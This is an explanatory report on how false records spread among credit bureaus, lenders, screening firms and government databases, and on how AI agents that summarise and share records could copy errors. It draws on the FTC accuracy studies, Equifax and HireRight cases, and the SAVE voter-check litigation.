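# Contesting and correcting errors that AI agents pass between institutions

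## How institutions share records and where AI agents come in

Banks, landlords, employers, insurers and government agencies keep records about people and share many of them with one another. A record is a stored statement about a person that an institution can act on, such as a note that she missed a loan payment. Sharing lets a lender learn from other lenders how an applicant has handled her debts, so a borrower with a good history can get a loan in minutes from a bank where nobody knows her. But false statements are shared as easily as true ones.

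AI agents now take part in this exchange. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as querying a database or writing to a file, with little step-by-step direction. There is little history of what happens when an agent gets a record wrong and other agents rely on it, but a great deal of history of what happens when a bank makes such an error. The United States has had credit bureaus since the late 1800s and a law on the accuracy of their reports, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, since 1970.

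A credit bureau collects records from lenders and others and sells reports on people. The earliest bureaus kept lists of customers who had not repaid local merchants. By the early 1970s the United States had more than 2,250 such firms, most of them local or regional. Computer databases then gave larger firms an advantage, and three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, are now at the centre of the system. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes how they work in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012). It took much of the description from the industry and did not use its supervisory powers to verify it.

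### From the bank to the bureau

Suppose Elizabeth Garcia pays her car loan on time in March, but her bank credits the money to someone else's account. The bank's system shows her loan as unpaid and, a month later, as 30 days late. Elizabeth is the record subject, the person the record is about. The bank is the furnisher, the institution that supplies the record to others.

Elizabeth is not a furnisher under the federal definition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement of the rules with the CFPB, explains in its *Information Furnishers Rule Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) that a person does not become a furnisher by giving a bureau information about herself, and a neighbour or friend who answers a bureau's questions about her does not become one either. Elizabeth has to submit her account of what happened in March another way, usually through a dispute, which is a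 formal claim that a record is wrong or incomplete.

No law requires the bank to report her loan. Banks report because they also buy reports, and the pooled data is worth more to each of them if everyone contributes. They also report because borrowers are more likely to pay if they know that a late payment will show up elsewhere. But banks have to pay for the reporting systems and investigate disputes, and they risk competitors using the data to poach good customers. Because reporting is voluntary, furnishers can stop if they find their duties too heavy, which matters for any proposal to add new ones.

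Once a month the bank sends the bureaus a file covering all its active accounts. Nearly every furnisher uses a standard format called Metro 2, which the bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), developed in 1997. A Metro 2 file opens with a header that identifies the furnisher and the period. Each account then has a "base segment" and, where needed, extra segments for details such as a co-signer or the original lender of a debt that has been transferred. The file ends with a trailer containing totals. Elizabeth's base segment holds her name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. It also holds the type and size of the loan, a status showing that the account is 30 to 59 days past due, the date the delinquency began and up to 24 months of payment history.

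The format lets thousands of institutions describe accounts in the same way, and automated scoring would be very hard without something like it. But a person's situation has to fit a code. For example, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CDIA and Metro 2 Approve New Special Comment Code for Debt Settlement* (2026), a furnisher should now attach the code "DS" when it has verified that a borrower is taking part in a for-profit debt settlement programme and expects this to change the repayment terms materially. The code does not apply to borrowers in credit counselling or on a debt management plan. This is a fairly fine distinction, and anyone who reads the code later has to know the rule to understand it. Only people who work for furnishers, data processors and similar users can access the rulebook, according to CDIA's *Metro 2® Format for Credit Reporting*.

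### Matching the record to a person

When the bank's file arrives, the bureau's software checks it for blank fields, duplicate accounts, balances above the credit limit, and closed accounts that suddenly have a new balance. Elizabeth's record passes, because there is nothing odd about a car loan that is 30 days late. This screening stops malformed records but lets through false ones that are well formed. In 2012 the bureaus did no checks beyond it. They did not ask borrowers whether a balance was right or audit furnishers' bookkeeping, and according to the CFPB, they generally relied on furnishers to report complete and accurate information.

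The bureau then has to decide whose file the record belongs in, which the industry calls matching. There is no master list of Americans, so matching software compares the name, address, date of birth, phone number and Social Security number in the incoming record with those in existing files. Many people share a name, and one person may use several. The 2000 census counted about 850,000 people named Garcia, and an Elizabeth Garcia may have applied for one card as Liz and another as Beth, or changed her surname when she married. A father and son with the same name and address are also a well-known difficulty. Because of these problems, TransUnion's *Getting Started*, a guide for furnishers, asks for full identifying details every month.

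The bureaus have matched records to people in different ways. At least one kept a single file per person and added each record to the file that fitted best. Under another method, a bureau gives each person an internal number, tags every loan, inquiry and court record with it, and assembles the report only when somebody asks for one. With either method, the bureau accepts a best match even when some identifiers disagree or are missing. The CFPB had no data on which method was more accurate.

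Matching can therefore create an error from a correct record. If a different Elizabeth Garcia missed a payment and the software puts her loan in our Elizabeth's file, that file is wrong even though the bank's report was accurate. Court records were particularly prone to mismatching in 2012 because, by one estimate, only 3% of them included a Social Security number.

### Who reads the file

Suppose the car loan is added to the right file, and Elizabeth then applies for a credit card, a flat and a job. The card issuer, the landlord and the employer are recipients, meaning that each receives the record and may act on it.

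The card issuer will probably buy a credit score along with the report. A credit score is a derived record, which means it is computed from other records. The most common kind ranks people by their chance of falling 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. FICO, the most widely used brand, runs from 300 to 850. The CFPB reproduced estimates that a single 30-day delinquency on a bank card would lower a FICO score of 780 by 90 to 110 points and a score of 680 by 60 to 80. These cases are hypothetical and concern cards, not car loans, but they suggest that an isolated false delinquency lowers scores most for people whose records are otherwise clean.

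The employer needs Elizabeth's permission to see her report and gets a modified version without her score or birth date. It can still include the late payment. Almost 60% of employers in a Society for Human Resource Management member survey, cited by the CFPB, used credit reports to screen applicants for at least some jobs. Landlords use the reports too, and so do many institutions that people may not expect. When the CFPB updated its list of consumer reporting companies in January 2025, it said the users of personal financial data included casinos, phone companies, volunteer organisations and government agencies that decide who qualifies for assistance.

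By this stage the false record exists in several places. Most of the largest furnishers send nearly all their accounts to all three bureaus, so three copies existed before anyone asked for a report. The card issuer, the landlord and the employer may each have kept another. Federal law requires a bureau to list in a person's file who has looked at it, but only for the past two years for employment checks and for at least one year in most other cases. A late payment can stay in the file for up to seven years, so it may still be there after the names of some who saw it have been dropped from the list.

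### How large the system is

In 2012, each national bureau held files on more than 200 million people. About 10,000 furnishers supplied the data, updating over 1.3 billion accounts in a typical month. The ten largest furnishers accounted for about 57% of the accounts, and the largest hundred for 76%.

Newer figures are less complete. A statement at a U.S. Senate hearing during the 2023–24 Congress again put the number of people in the system at more than 200 million. The FTC cites a CFPB estimate of 16,000 furnishers, which comes from a 2020 filing and excludes car dealers under the FTC's jurisdiction. The difference between the two counts does not measure growth, because they do not cover the same thing. For monthly volume, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) gives only "billions of pieces of data", which is not a count of accounts.

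The debts behind the records are easier to estimate. The New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, put household debt at about $18.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Of that, 4.7%, or nearly $900 billion, was in some stage of delinquency, according to Fox Business' *New York Fed finds credit card and auto loan delinquencies remain elevated*. Some of that debt may be recorded as delinquent by mistake, because the New York Fed draws its sample from Equifax's files.

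### The same chain with agents in it

Suppose Elizabeth now applies for a mortgage at a lender that uses AI agents. The first agent extracts figures from her credit report and the documents she uploads. A second agent summarises the file and writes that the applicant "has recently fallen behind on a car loan". A third applies the lender's policy to the summary and either declines the application or raises the rate. The last agent writes the outcome, with a reason, to a shared store, a database that other agents and perhaps other companies consult.

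The lender here is the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent and on whose behalf the agent acts. Four agents may share one deployer or each have a different one, and the firm that built the software may not be a deployer.

This chain differs from the older one in two ways. First, the summary is derived from other records, as a credit score is, but no fixed formula produced it. When a file is corrected, a bureau can rerun the scoring model to get the new score. A sentence in a summary has no such mechanical link to the entry it came from unless somebody has built one. Second, the lender's agent supplies a record to others when it writes to the shared store, which makes the lender something like a furnisher. Most furnishers of credit data also use it, so this dual role has a precedent. But a bank reports to the bureaus through a monthly file in a known format, while an agent can write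 whenever it finishes a task, in whatever words it produces.

Clerks and loan officers used to do much of this work, reading the documents, writing up the file and recording the result. As late as 2012, contractors went to courthouses and typed about 70% of the civil judgments and tax liens that reached the bureaus, at some 200 entries a day each. But large national lenders have used scoring since the 1970s, and automated underwriting of mortgages spread in the 1990s, so PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) oversimplifies when it contrasts today's agents with a long era in which "the loan decision sat with a human". Agents add the less structured work around the score, which older software handled badly: reading papers, judging what matters in them, and putting the result into words.

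That article also describes one of the clearer deployments, an agent called MAYA from the mortgage software company Tavant. MAYA works inside a portal that joins loan applications, decisions and servicing. An estate agent can type a single prompt, and MAYA produces a pre-approval letter for a named buyer at a stated amount. A seller may well act on such a letter, so it counts as a record. By Tavant's own figures, the platform supports more than 400,000 borrowers, and refinancing applications take a third less time. According to the article, lenders must give agents permissions as they would employees and keep unalterable logs of every action.

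The bureaus are moving in the same direction. *Experian expands into AI agents with ServiceNow partnership* (Gillin, 2026) reports that agents from the business-software company ServiceNow will connect to Experian's data and analytics platform. Most early customers use the service to manage the risks of their own statistical models, which is far removed from making decisions about individuals. Experian also names employee onboarding and verification as a use, which is much closer to such decisions. Experian routes agent traffic through a common gateway, gives each agent the least access its task needs, and has agents test one another for compliance with rules. These are sensible limits on what an agent can access, but they might not catch Elizabeth's late payment, because an agent that reads it and passes it on is doing what it has permission to do.

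TransUnion already uses AI to help with matching, and its *Annual Report 2025* says the company is building agents into its analytics products to automate the work from end to end. The company also expects customers to use more data as they adopt AI. Equifax uses agents in its internal processes and, after early productivity gains, doubled its forecast of three-year savings from AI to $150 million, according to PYMNTS's *Early AI Gains Prompt Equifax to Double Savings Forecast to $150 Million* (2026).

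Elizabeth's mortgage application is a composite, because none of these companies describes the whole chain of four agents passing one person's record between institutions. The companies' cases don't involve benefits or health records, but they do show that agents work at several links in the chain, in the bureaus and among the lenders who buy from them. The people whose records are shared have agents too. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) says that language models and AI agents are complicating the handling of complaints and adding to the demands on companies and government.

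Suppose, finally, that Elizabeth's bank finds the misplaced payment in June and fixes its ledger. The bank sends the correction to the three bureaus in its next monthly file. It does not send it to the landlord who turned her down in May, or to the mortgage lender's shared store, which still holds a sentence about a car loan that the next agent to look her up could read. Elizabeth may not know that the sentence exists, the bank does not know, and the lender has no particular reason to doubt it. Once a wrong record has been copied, who can find it, challenge it, and remove every copy?

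## What counts as an error and how often records are wrong

Elizabeth's late payment is an easy case. The record is false because it shows that she didn't pay in March, and she did. Other records are harder to classify, so any count of errors depends on which of them it includes.

Some records are accurate at first but later become outdated. Suppose Elizabeth really had missed the March payment and had caught up in April. A July report that still lists her as past due would be out of date, although an entry in her payment history showing the March payment as late would still be correct. Criminal records can also become outdated. In Senate testimony in 2013, Maneesha Mithal of the FTC described a case against HireRight, a company that screens job applicants. The agency alleged that HireRight had not taken reasonable steps to keep its reports current, such as removing expunged criminal records.

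A record can also be incomplete. Say Elizabeth owes $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and the issuer doesn't report the limit. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), the highest past balance is reportedly often used instead. If her highest balance was $2,500, she appears to be using 80% of her credit instead of 20%, which lowers her score even though every figure in the record is correct. Federal Reserve researchers who examined one bureau's files found no limit for about a third of open revolving accounts in 1999 and for 14% in 2003. The FTC uses "completeness" more broadly to mean how much a file contains, so a file with rent payments is more complete than one without. But a landlord who has no duty to report rent payments makes no error by leaving them out, and error rates don't count such gaps.

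The other Elizabeth Garcia's overdue loan is a true record attached to the wrong person. If the bank checks only whether the loan is overdue, it will confirm the record, so it also has to check whose loan it is.

A record may be literally true and still mislead. According to Mithal, HireRight also listed the same criminal offence several times in one report. Even if each entry was accurate, an employer might take the applicant for a repeat offender. Agents that write summaries can easily make this kind of error. If Elizabeth was once five weeks late and then paid in full, the sentence "has recently fallen behind on a car loan" is literally defensible, but most readers will assume she is still behind.

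The hardest records to classify state a legal conclusion, usually that somebody owes a debt. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) describes the case of Sessa, whose TransUnion report showed almost $20,000 owing on a car lease. She maintained that she did not owe it under the terms of the lease. Checking a ledger cannot settle that dispute, because the answer depends on what the lease says. In another case, a court had convicted an employee of crimes that included opening a credit card in an employer's name. Chase still held the employer responsible because the employer's bank accounts had been paying the bills, which suggested that the employee had authority to use the card. Courts have disagreed about when such disputes concern an inaccuracy. Researchers will count fewer errors if they accept the furnisher's view of these debts rather than the record subject's.

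### Which errors are material

A misspelled street name and a false delinquency are both errors, but only the delinquency is likely to keep Elizabeth from getting a loan. The FTC called an error material if it concerned information that commonly goes into a credit score. Such information included late payments, debts in collection, wrong balances, debts counted twice, applications for credit, and accounts belonging to someone else. Errors in names, addresses and employers, known as header information, did not count as material.

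This definition is practical, since a researcher can apply it before knowing whether the alleged error is real. But it fits only one use of the file, which is scoring. An employer sees no score and may care about things that a score ignores. Header information also affects matching, and it can keep people from seeing their own files. One respondent to the Consumer Reports survey could not get a report because Experian's identity check asked about an ex-husband and his wife. The boundary is even less clear with an AI agent. A scoring model has a fixed list of inputs, whereas an agent that reads the whole file might give weight to an old address or a gap in employment, and its deployer might not know.

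### What 1,001 people found in their reports

Before 2012, estimates of credit report accuracy varied widely. A 1992 study for the credit bureaus' trade association implied that 0.24% of rejected applicants were turned down because of errors. In 2004 a consumer group, U.S. PIRG, reported serious errors or other mistakes in 79% of the reports it surveyed. Both figures can be right, because they count different things in different groups of people. Neither study involved record subjects, furnishers and bureaus together. Congress had ordered the FTC in 2003 to study accuracy properly.

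The researchers began with a random sample from the databases of the three national bureaus. They knew from pilot studies that people with low credit scores were less likely to reply and more likely to find errors, so they divided the population into 25 score bands and sent extra invitations to people in the lower bands. They also offered $75 to people with below-average scores and $25 to everyone else. 1,001 people gave usable answers and reviewed 2,968 reports, nearly three each.

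A trained associate reviewed the reports with each participant by telephone and cleared up misunderstandings. If the participant still thought something material was wrong, the associate prepared a dispute letter to each bureau concerned, for the participant to sign and post. Meanwhile, an analyst at FICO calculated what the participant's score would be if every allegation were true. The team waited at least eight weeks before drawing the reports again. Where a bureau had made only some of the requested changes, FICO applied those changes to a saved copy of the original report and rescored it, so that the effect of ordinary events, such as a new card balance, would not be counted as the effect of a correction.

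Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) disputed at least one potentially material error. At least one bureau made a change for 206 of them (79%), or 21% of all participants. A score changed for 129 people (13%), and 52 (5%) moved to a better risk tier, which could get them a cheaper car loan.

| Outcome | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed as having a potentially material error | 262 (26%) | 572 (19.3%) |
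| At least one change after the dispute | 206 (21%) | 399 (13.4%) |
| Change in credit score | 129 (13%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Better risk tier | 52 (5%) | 65 (2.2%) |

Most disputed items were details of ordinary accounts or debts in collection. People said that 413 of the 502 disputed collection entries with known outcomes were not theirs.

The effect on scores was usually small. Scores rose on 195 reports, and half of those rises were under 15 points, though 27 people had at least one score rise by more than 50. The number of people who moved up a tier depends on where lenders set the cutoffs, and falls from 52 to 37 with the score bands that the CFPB uses. In the FTC press release, the head of the FTC's economics bureau called the results "eye-opening", but he was referring to how many people had errors. The report describes the effect on scores as "generally modest".

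### Is a changed record a wrong record?

The FTC study counted an item as wrong only if a bureau altered or deleted it after a dispute. The FTC was open about this, but people often cite the 21% figure without mentioning it.

The rule can count too many errors. A bureau has to delete or change an item if the furnisher does not verify it in time, so an accurate record may be deleted because the furnisher did not respond. Some furnishers change whatever a customer disputes, regardless of what their own files show, according to Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013) in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*. The FTC also reported a stricter figure, the 97 people (9.7%) who had every item they disputed changed in some way that addressed the complaint.

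It can also count too few errors. The bureaus changed nothing for 56 people and left some disputed items standing for another 109, and some of these people were surely right. Elizabeth could easily have been one of them. Her bank credited her payment to another account, so if it checked the disputed record only against its own ledger, the two would match. The team also never received confirmation that 23 of the 262 people had posted their letters, and an error that nobody disputed could not count as confirmed.

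The study also missed most errors in people's favour, because participants knew which entries were hurting their scores and tended to dispute those. Corrections lowered the score on only 16 reports, which the FTC considered almost certainly an undercount of the errors that help people.

There is direct evidence that a bureau's decision to change a disputed item is an unreliable sign that the item was wrong. When participants disputed the same item at all three bureaus, the bureaus handled it differently in 30.5% of cases. One might delete an account that another left untouched. If both held the same record, it can't have been wrong at only one of them.

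If every allegation were true, 26% of participants noticed a material error, compared with the 21% who got a change. The true figure could lie outside that range, since people miss errors and some changes removed accurate records. The sample may also be biased, because only 3.9% of those invited took part and people who suspect an error have more reason to accept. But participants had already disputed more accounts than non-participants, so some of their errors may have been corrected before the study began. The FTC expected any resulting bias to be modest, and its comparisons with non-participants mostly support that.

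### Other counts

The industry had already paid for a study, published in 2011 by the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC), a research group with funding from the bureaus' trade association. Its 2,338 participants, recruited from a market-research panel, reviewed 3,876 reports and saw a possible inaccuracy in 19.1% of them. Turner and colleagues, who work at PERC, compare this with 23.9% for the FTC study and conclude that the results are similar for practical purposes.

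The 23.9% is the share of reports about which participants sent dispute letters, including letters about minor errors, whereas PERC's 19.1% covers every report in which a participant noticed a possible error, disputed or not. PERC's participants filed disputes about only 7.4% of reports, so the gap in how often participants disputed reports was much wider than the gap between the two headline figures.

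Part of the reason is that PERC's sample contained too many people with high scores, but Turner and colleagues estimate that correcting for this adds only about one percentage point to the 19.1%. The help participants received probably mattered more. PERC gave people a written guide and left them to file their own disputes, while the FTC's participants had an expert on the telephone and a letter ready to sign.

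This also affects how many scores rose. Corrections raised the score on 3.1% of reports in PERC's study and 6.6% in the FTC's. PERC's figure rises to 6.4% if people who did not dispute are assumed to have done as well as those who did. That assumption looks generous. The FTC notes that when PERC's researchers asked the remaining non-disputers for their reasons, 61% said that the error was too small to bother with or that they weren't sure it was an error. Large increases were rare in both studies. Scores rose by at least 25 points on about 2% of reports in one and just under 1% in the other.

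Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, has asked volunteers to check their own files. Ejaz (2021) told Congress that 34% of nearly 6,000 participants had found an error, with 29% finding wrong personal information and 11% finding wrong account information. In the 2024 survey, 44% of the 3,253 people who were able to get a report found an error. Wrong personal information was reported by 34%, and a mistake about a debt by 27%.

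Much of the rise over those three years could come from a change in who answered the surveys, so it isn't good evidence that reports got much worse. Anyone could choose to take part in either survey, and nobody checked whether the errors were real. Sandler (2021) judged in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, a CFPB study, that the 2021 sample overrepresented groups that tend to have fewer errors. The 2024 survey leaned the other way. It recruited partly by text message through WorkMoney, a nonprofit that tries to lower people's living costs, and about a third of respondents had household incomes below $20,000.

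Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2023) used a nationally representative sample of 2,087 adults. Of those who had ever checked a credit report, 11% had spotted an error. But the survey relied on what people remembered, and no one went through a report with them.

The 2012 study therefore appears to be the last in which a representative sample of Americans examined their actual reports and disputed what they found. For its 2015 follow-up, which the trade news site insideARM describes as the final study in the series, the FTC returned to earlier participants with unresolved disputes. Since 2012, the bureaus have removed paid medical debts and medical collections under $500, according to Consumer Reports, and collections made up about a third of the items disputed in the 2012 study. Complaints to the CFPB about errors rose from about 165,000 in 2021 to 431,000 in 2023, but complaints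 also rise when more people check their files or learn how to complain. These sources don't show whether the error rate is higher or lower today than in 2012.

### Per record, per report or per person

In the 2012 results, a quarter of people disputed a material error, yet 97.8% of reports had no error whose correction moved the person to a better tier. Both statements are true, but they define an error differently and use different denominators. Even specialists get the denominator wrong. Turner and colleagues warn readers not to confuse rates per person with rates per report, but their own abstract says 2.2% of participants moved up a tier, when the correct figures are 2.2% of reports and 5.2% of participants. The web summary of Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* gives the 34% with wrong personal information as a share of those who found an error, while the full report gives it as a share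 of everyone who checked. If the summary were right, only about 15% of those who checked would have had such an error.

The same set of records can have a low error rate per record and a much higher one per person. Suppose that each record has a 1% chance of being wrong and that errors are independent. For a person with 20 records, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 0.82, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one error.

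So the error rate per person can rise even when the data gets no worse. Turner and colleagues describe a bureau that collects data from ten sources, each with errors for 1% of people. Nearly 10% of the bureau's files will contain an error, and adding more sources will raise that share. They prefer a rate per account for tracking quality over time, which makes sense for judging the bureau's work. But Elizabeth applies for a mortgage with her whole file, and one bad record may be enough to get her application rejected.

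Errors cluster in the same people's reports. In the 2012 figures, bureaus changed 13.4% of reports. If errors had fallen independently on each person's three reports, about 35% of people would have had at least one report changed, but only 21% did. This is presumably because a furnisher sends the same wrong record to several bureaus and because some people, such as those with many debts in collection, are more exposed than others. Using the rate per record to estimate how many people were affected would therefore have given too high a number and missed how many errors some of them had.

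The FTC could not publish an error rate per record because it had no count of all the items in the reports, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. White participants averaged about 20 accounts per report and others about 18, which suggests some 58,000 accounts in all. The bureaus changed 395 disputed account items, or roughly 0.7% of that total. This estimate excludes collections and any errors that nobody noticed.

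Sandler measured the share of accounts that furnishers marked as disputed. Among accounts opened between 2012 and 2019, the share ever marked ranged from 0.5% for store cards to 2.1% for general credit cards. These are not error rates, because a mark does not show who was right. The data also came from quarterly snapshots of one bureau's files, so they miss disputes that began and ended between snapshots.

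### What an agent network would have to measure

Suppose the mortgage lender from Elizabeth's application wants to publish an error rate for its four agents. It would need to count everything the agents write about people, because the share of test tasks they get wrong does not show how many real people have a wrong record. It would also have to decide what counts as one record. "Has recently fallen behind on a car loan" makes at least three claims: that a payment was missed, that this was recent, and that the loan was for a car. If the sentence is wrong and three other agents copy it, the lender has one original error and four wrong records. It should publish both numbers, along with the number of people affected.

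Next, the lender would have to draw a random sample from all the records, including those that nobody has challenged, and show them to the people they describe. It would also need evidence from outside the network, such as bank statements and contracts. An agent that checks a summary against the shared store it came from is like Elizabeth's bank consulting its own ledger. For records stating that a debt is owed, the lender would have to report unresolved cases separately instead of counting them as accurate.

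The people in the sample will overlook some errors. Turner and colleagues suggest planting known errors in credit reports to see how many of them consumers spot. A lender could do this with volunteers who know about the test, and keep the altered records out of real decisions. If the volunteers find 60 of 100 planted errors, and the planted errors resemble real ones, then an observed error rate of 3% implies a true rate of about 5%.

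The lender could find out which errors are material by using FICO's method of rerunning the decision on a saved copy of the file, correcting only the wrong record. Unlike a scoring formula, an AI agent may give different answers for the same file, so the lender would have to run the original and corrected files many times each and compare how often the agent declines the application.

Finally, it would have to publish an error rate per person as well as per record, because agents write so much that even a low error rate per record can affect many people. If agents made 200 statements about each applicant and got one in a thousand wrong, about 18% of applicants would have at least one false statement on file, assuming the errors were independent.

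## How a wrong record spreads through linked databases

Elizabeth's bank recorded a late payment for Elizabeth in its ledger. By June, as many as seven other organisations held a copy of that entry or information based on it.

Wrong records spread in four main ways, and each needs a different repair. The simplest is copying, as when the bureaus took the late payment from the bank's monthly file. A bureau may also match a record to the wrong person, as with the two Elizabeth Garcias. A company that computes a derived record, such as a credit score, passes on any mistake in its inputs and can add new ones through faulty code. Finally, an organisation may reuse data that was good enough for its original purpose but not for a new one that nobody planned for.

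### Copies that outlive the original

The FTC accused HireRight Solutions, an employment screening company, of reporting expunged convictions. The company worked mainly with copies of public records. According to the Justice Department, it combined court records and other public information into profiles for thousands of employers, mostly in trucking. The FTC's complaint, *United States of America v. HireRight Solutions, Inc* (2012), was the agency's first against an employment screening firm. HireRight agreed to pay $2.6 million to settle the case. The FTC said in its settlement announcement that the company did not admit to breaking the law, so the details of the case are still allegations.

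When a court expunges a conviction, it changes its own files. A screening company that copied the conviction a year earlier still has it, and will keep reporting it to employers unless the company checks the court's files again or someone tells it to remove the entry.

One file can also contain several copies of the same record. HireRight, for example, allegedly listed one offence several times. The complaint does not explain how, but this could easily happen to any company that draws on several sources. If a county court and a state database both hold a record of a conviction, with slightly different dates or wording, software that looks only for exact duplicates will keep both records.

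Equifax had a similar problem in March 2022, when a coding error duplicated disputed debts in collection in 46,400 people's files. The details come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), an order that Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings. A person who complained about one wrong debt could end up with two. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, over six months later, although they were all in its own files and it knew what to look for. During the clean-up it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

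### Records matched to the wrong person

HireRight also allegedly sent employers reports that included records of people whose names or dates of birth differed from the applicant's. The FTC called such reports obviously erroneous because the public record contained details that would have exposed the mismatch. Some applicants with inaccurate reports then failed to get jobs, according to the complaint.

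A screening company has a reason to accept loose matches. If it requires every detail to agree, it will miss the convictions of people who have changed their names or whose birth date a clerk mistyped, and an employer who hires one of them may blame the company. Mistakes caused by loose matching mostly harm the applicant, who is not the company's customer.

The applicant may also be the last to find out about a wrong record. Under federal law, a screening company that reports public records likely to hurt someone's chances of getting a job must either tell the person at the time or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. The FTC alleged that HireRight did neither. The company started preparing its notices on the day it sent the report to the employer electronically, and the process typically took more than a day. An employer could therefore reject an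 applicant before HireRight had mailed her notice.

When a record is matched to the wrong person, the company has to detach it from that person's file rather than delete it from its source, because the record is true of someone else. The company may also have to add it to that other person's file. If the real offender's file lacks the conviction, both people's reports are wrong, but the offender has no reason to complain.

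### Wrong scores from correct files

A credit bureau turns the entries in a credit file into attributes, such as the number of months since the last late payment. A scoring model then combines these attributes, rather than the entries themselves, into a score. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated the attributes, and some that should have depended on the current date then depended on a fixed one. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" on a live server.

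Suppose Elizabeth made a late card payment in March 2020. Two years later, the attribute should have shown 24 months since her last late payment. If the fixed date was in March 2021, it would have shown 12, and the model would have treated the late payment as a year more recent than it was.

Equifax used the faulty code until 8 April. By its own analysis, scores were at least 10 points too low for more than 600,000 people, and at least 25 points too low for 139,000 of them. The CFPB concluded that lenders may have offered thousands of people worse terms as a result. The order mostly concerns the handling of disputes and gives no count of people whose scores were too high.

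People could not have found this error by checking their credit reports, because every entry could be correct. Equifax also sold the faulty attributes separately, and other firms used them to calculate their own scores. Correcting Equifax's code would not have corrected those scores.

Rerunning the corrected code fixes the score but doesn't change the lender's decision. If a bank charged someone a higher rate in March because of a wrong score, the correct score in April did not automatically prompt the bank to reopen the loan.

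Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action by borrowers in a federal court in Georgia, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. If the money went equally to 600,000 people, each would get about $167 before legal fees. Many of them probably lost nothing, because the lower score left them in the same risk tier. But a borrower whose rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point on a $300,000 thirty-year mortgage would pay over $40 more a month, so $167 would cover about four months of the increase.

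### Social Security data on the voter rolls

Reuse can cause harm even when the organisation that keeps the data has done everything its own work requires. The clearest recent case is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) service that government agencies use to check the immigration status of people who apply for benefits and licences. Some states have also used it to check voters since 2005. Until 2025, officials had to look people up one at a time, using an immigration number that most people born in the United States don't have and that election offices often don't know.

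In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS and the Social Security Administration (SSA) to help states check voters' citizenship. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched an expanded SAVE a week later. State officials could now upload a list of voters and search by Social Security number or its last four digits.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how a search works in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling on the new system. SAVE sends each voter's details to the SSA, which returns a citizenship code and a note of whether the name, birth date and number match. If the code shows that the voter is a citizen, the search ends. If it suggests that the voter is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems, and an analyst may review the results. If there is no immigration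 number, the automated search stops and SAVE requests more information from the state. Under the standard agreement, a state that gets any answer other than "U.S. citizen" must contact the voter for proof.

The SSA's citizenship codes can be out of date because a person who gets a Social Security number as an immigrant and later becomes a citizen doesn't have to tell the SSA until she requests a replacement card or claims a benefit. An outdated code does little harm to the number's main purpose, which is to credit earnings to the right worker. But when the code is used to check a voter roll, it can make a citizen look like a noncitizen. Internal DHS documents from July and September 2025 warned that inaccurate data "could cause incomplete or false results". DHS still ran SAVE on the assumption that the SSA's data was accurate.

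Reusing the data also created more copies and more chances for false matches. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found in government documents that SAVE keeps both the voter data that states upload and the search results. Every search therefore creates new copies. False matches are a risk because many states collect only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number. There are about 10,000 possible endings, so roughly 1,800 of Texas's 18 million voters share each one. Names and birth dates narrow this down, but names vary between databases. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official, worried that a state might disenfranchise a Jane Smith who is a citizen because another Jane Smith isn't.

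Four naturalised citizens told the court that Texas had asked them for proof of citizenship within thirty days. Two sent it and stayed registered. Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two, one without her knowledge, and both were still off the rolls when they gave their statements. Texas had also announced that it would refer to its attorney general anyone who had voted and whom it deemed a noncitizen based on SAVE results. An old entry in a Social Security file could therefore lead to a criminal investigation.

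### The government's defence and the court cases

Sauer (2026), the government's lawyer before the Supreme Court, argues in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that SAVE reports whether the federal government can confirm a person's citizenship but does not disqualify anybody. The states decide what to do next. Unresolved cases go through 16 further systems and then to an analyst, who may consult paper records. Sauer adds that a 1996 law requires DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship, and that the old system could not answer many of them.

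By late August 2025, SAVE had identified 96.3% of the voters states had checked as citizens, according to a document ProPublica reviewed, so officials had no need to contact those people about their citizenship. A Social Security record is useful evidence that someone is a citizen, even though a record that lists someone as a noncitizen may be out of date. Experts ProPublica consulted said the data could help confirm citizens in bulk, but states should not use it to make a final decision that someone isn't a citizen.

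The defence is weaker on what SAVE reports to the states. Sauer writes that it never definitively asserts that a person is not a citizen. But according to the district court, one possible answer after manual review is "Lawful Permanent Resident", which means a noncitizen. Texas also told one of the four voters that SAVE records showed she was not a citizen, when the government had said only that it could not confirm her citizenship. The safeguards are also limited because the further systems are used only if somebody has the voter's immigration number, which may be missing.

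On 22 June 2026, the district court set the expanded system aside, partly under the Privacy Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after a public outcry over plans for a central federal data bank. The Act allows an agency to share a record without the person's consent as a "routine use", but only for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record. The court held that checking voters was not compatible with the SSA's reasons for collecting the data. It also found violations of the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule and of the duty to give notice and invite comments before changing how a system uses records. Having found these violations, it did not decide whether the data met the Privacy Act's accuracy standard.

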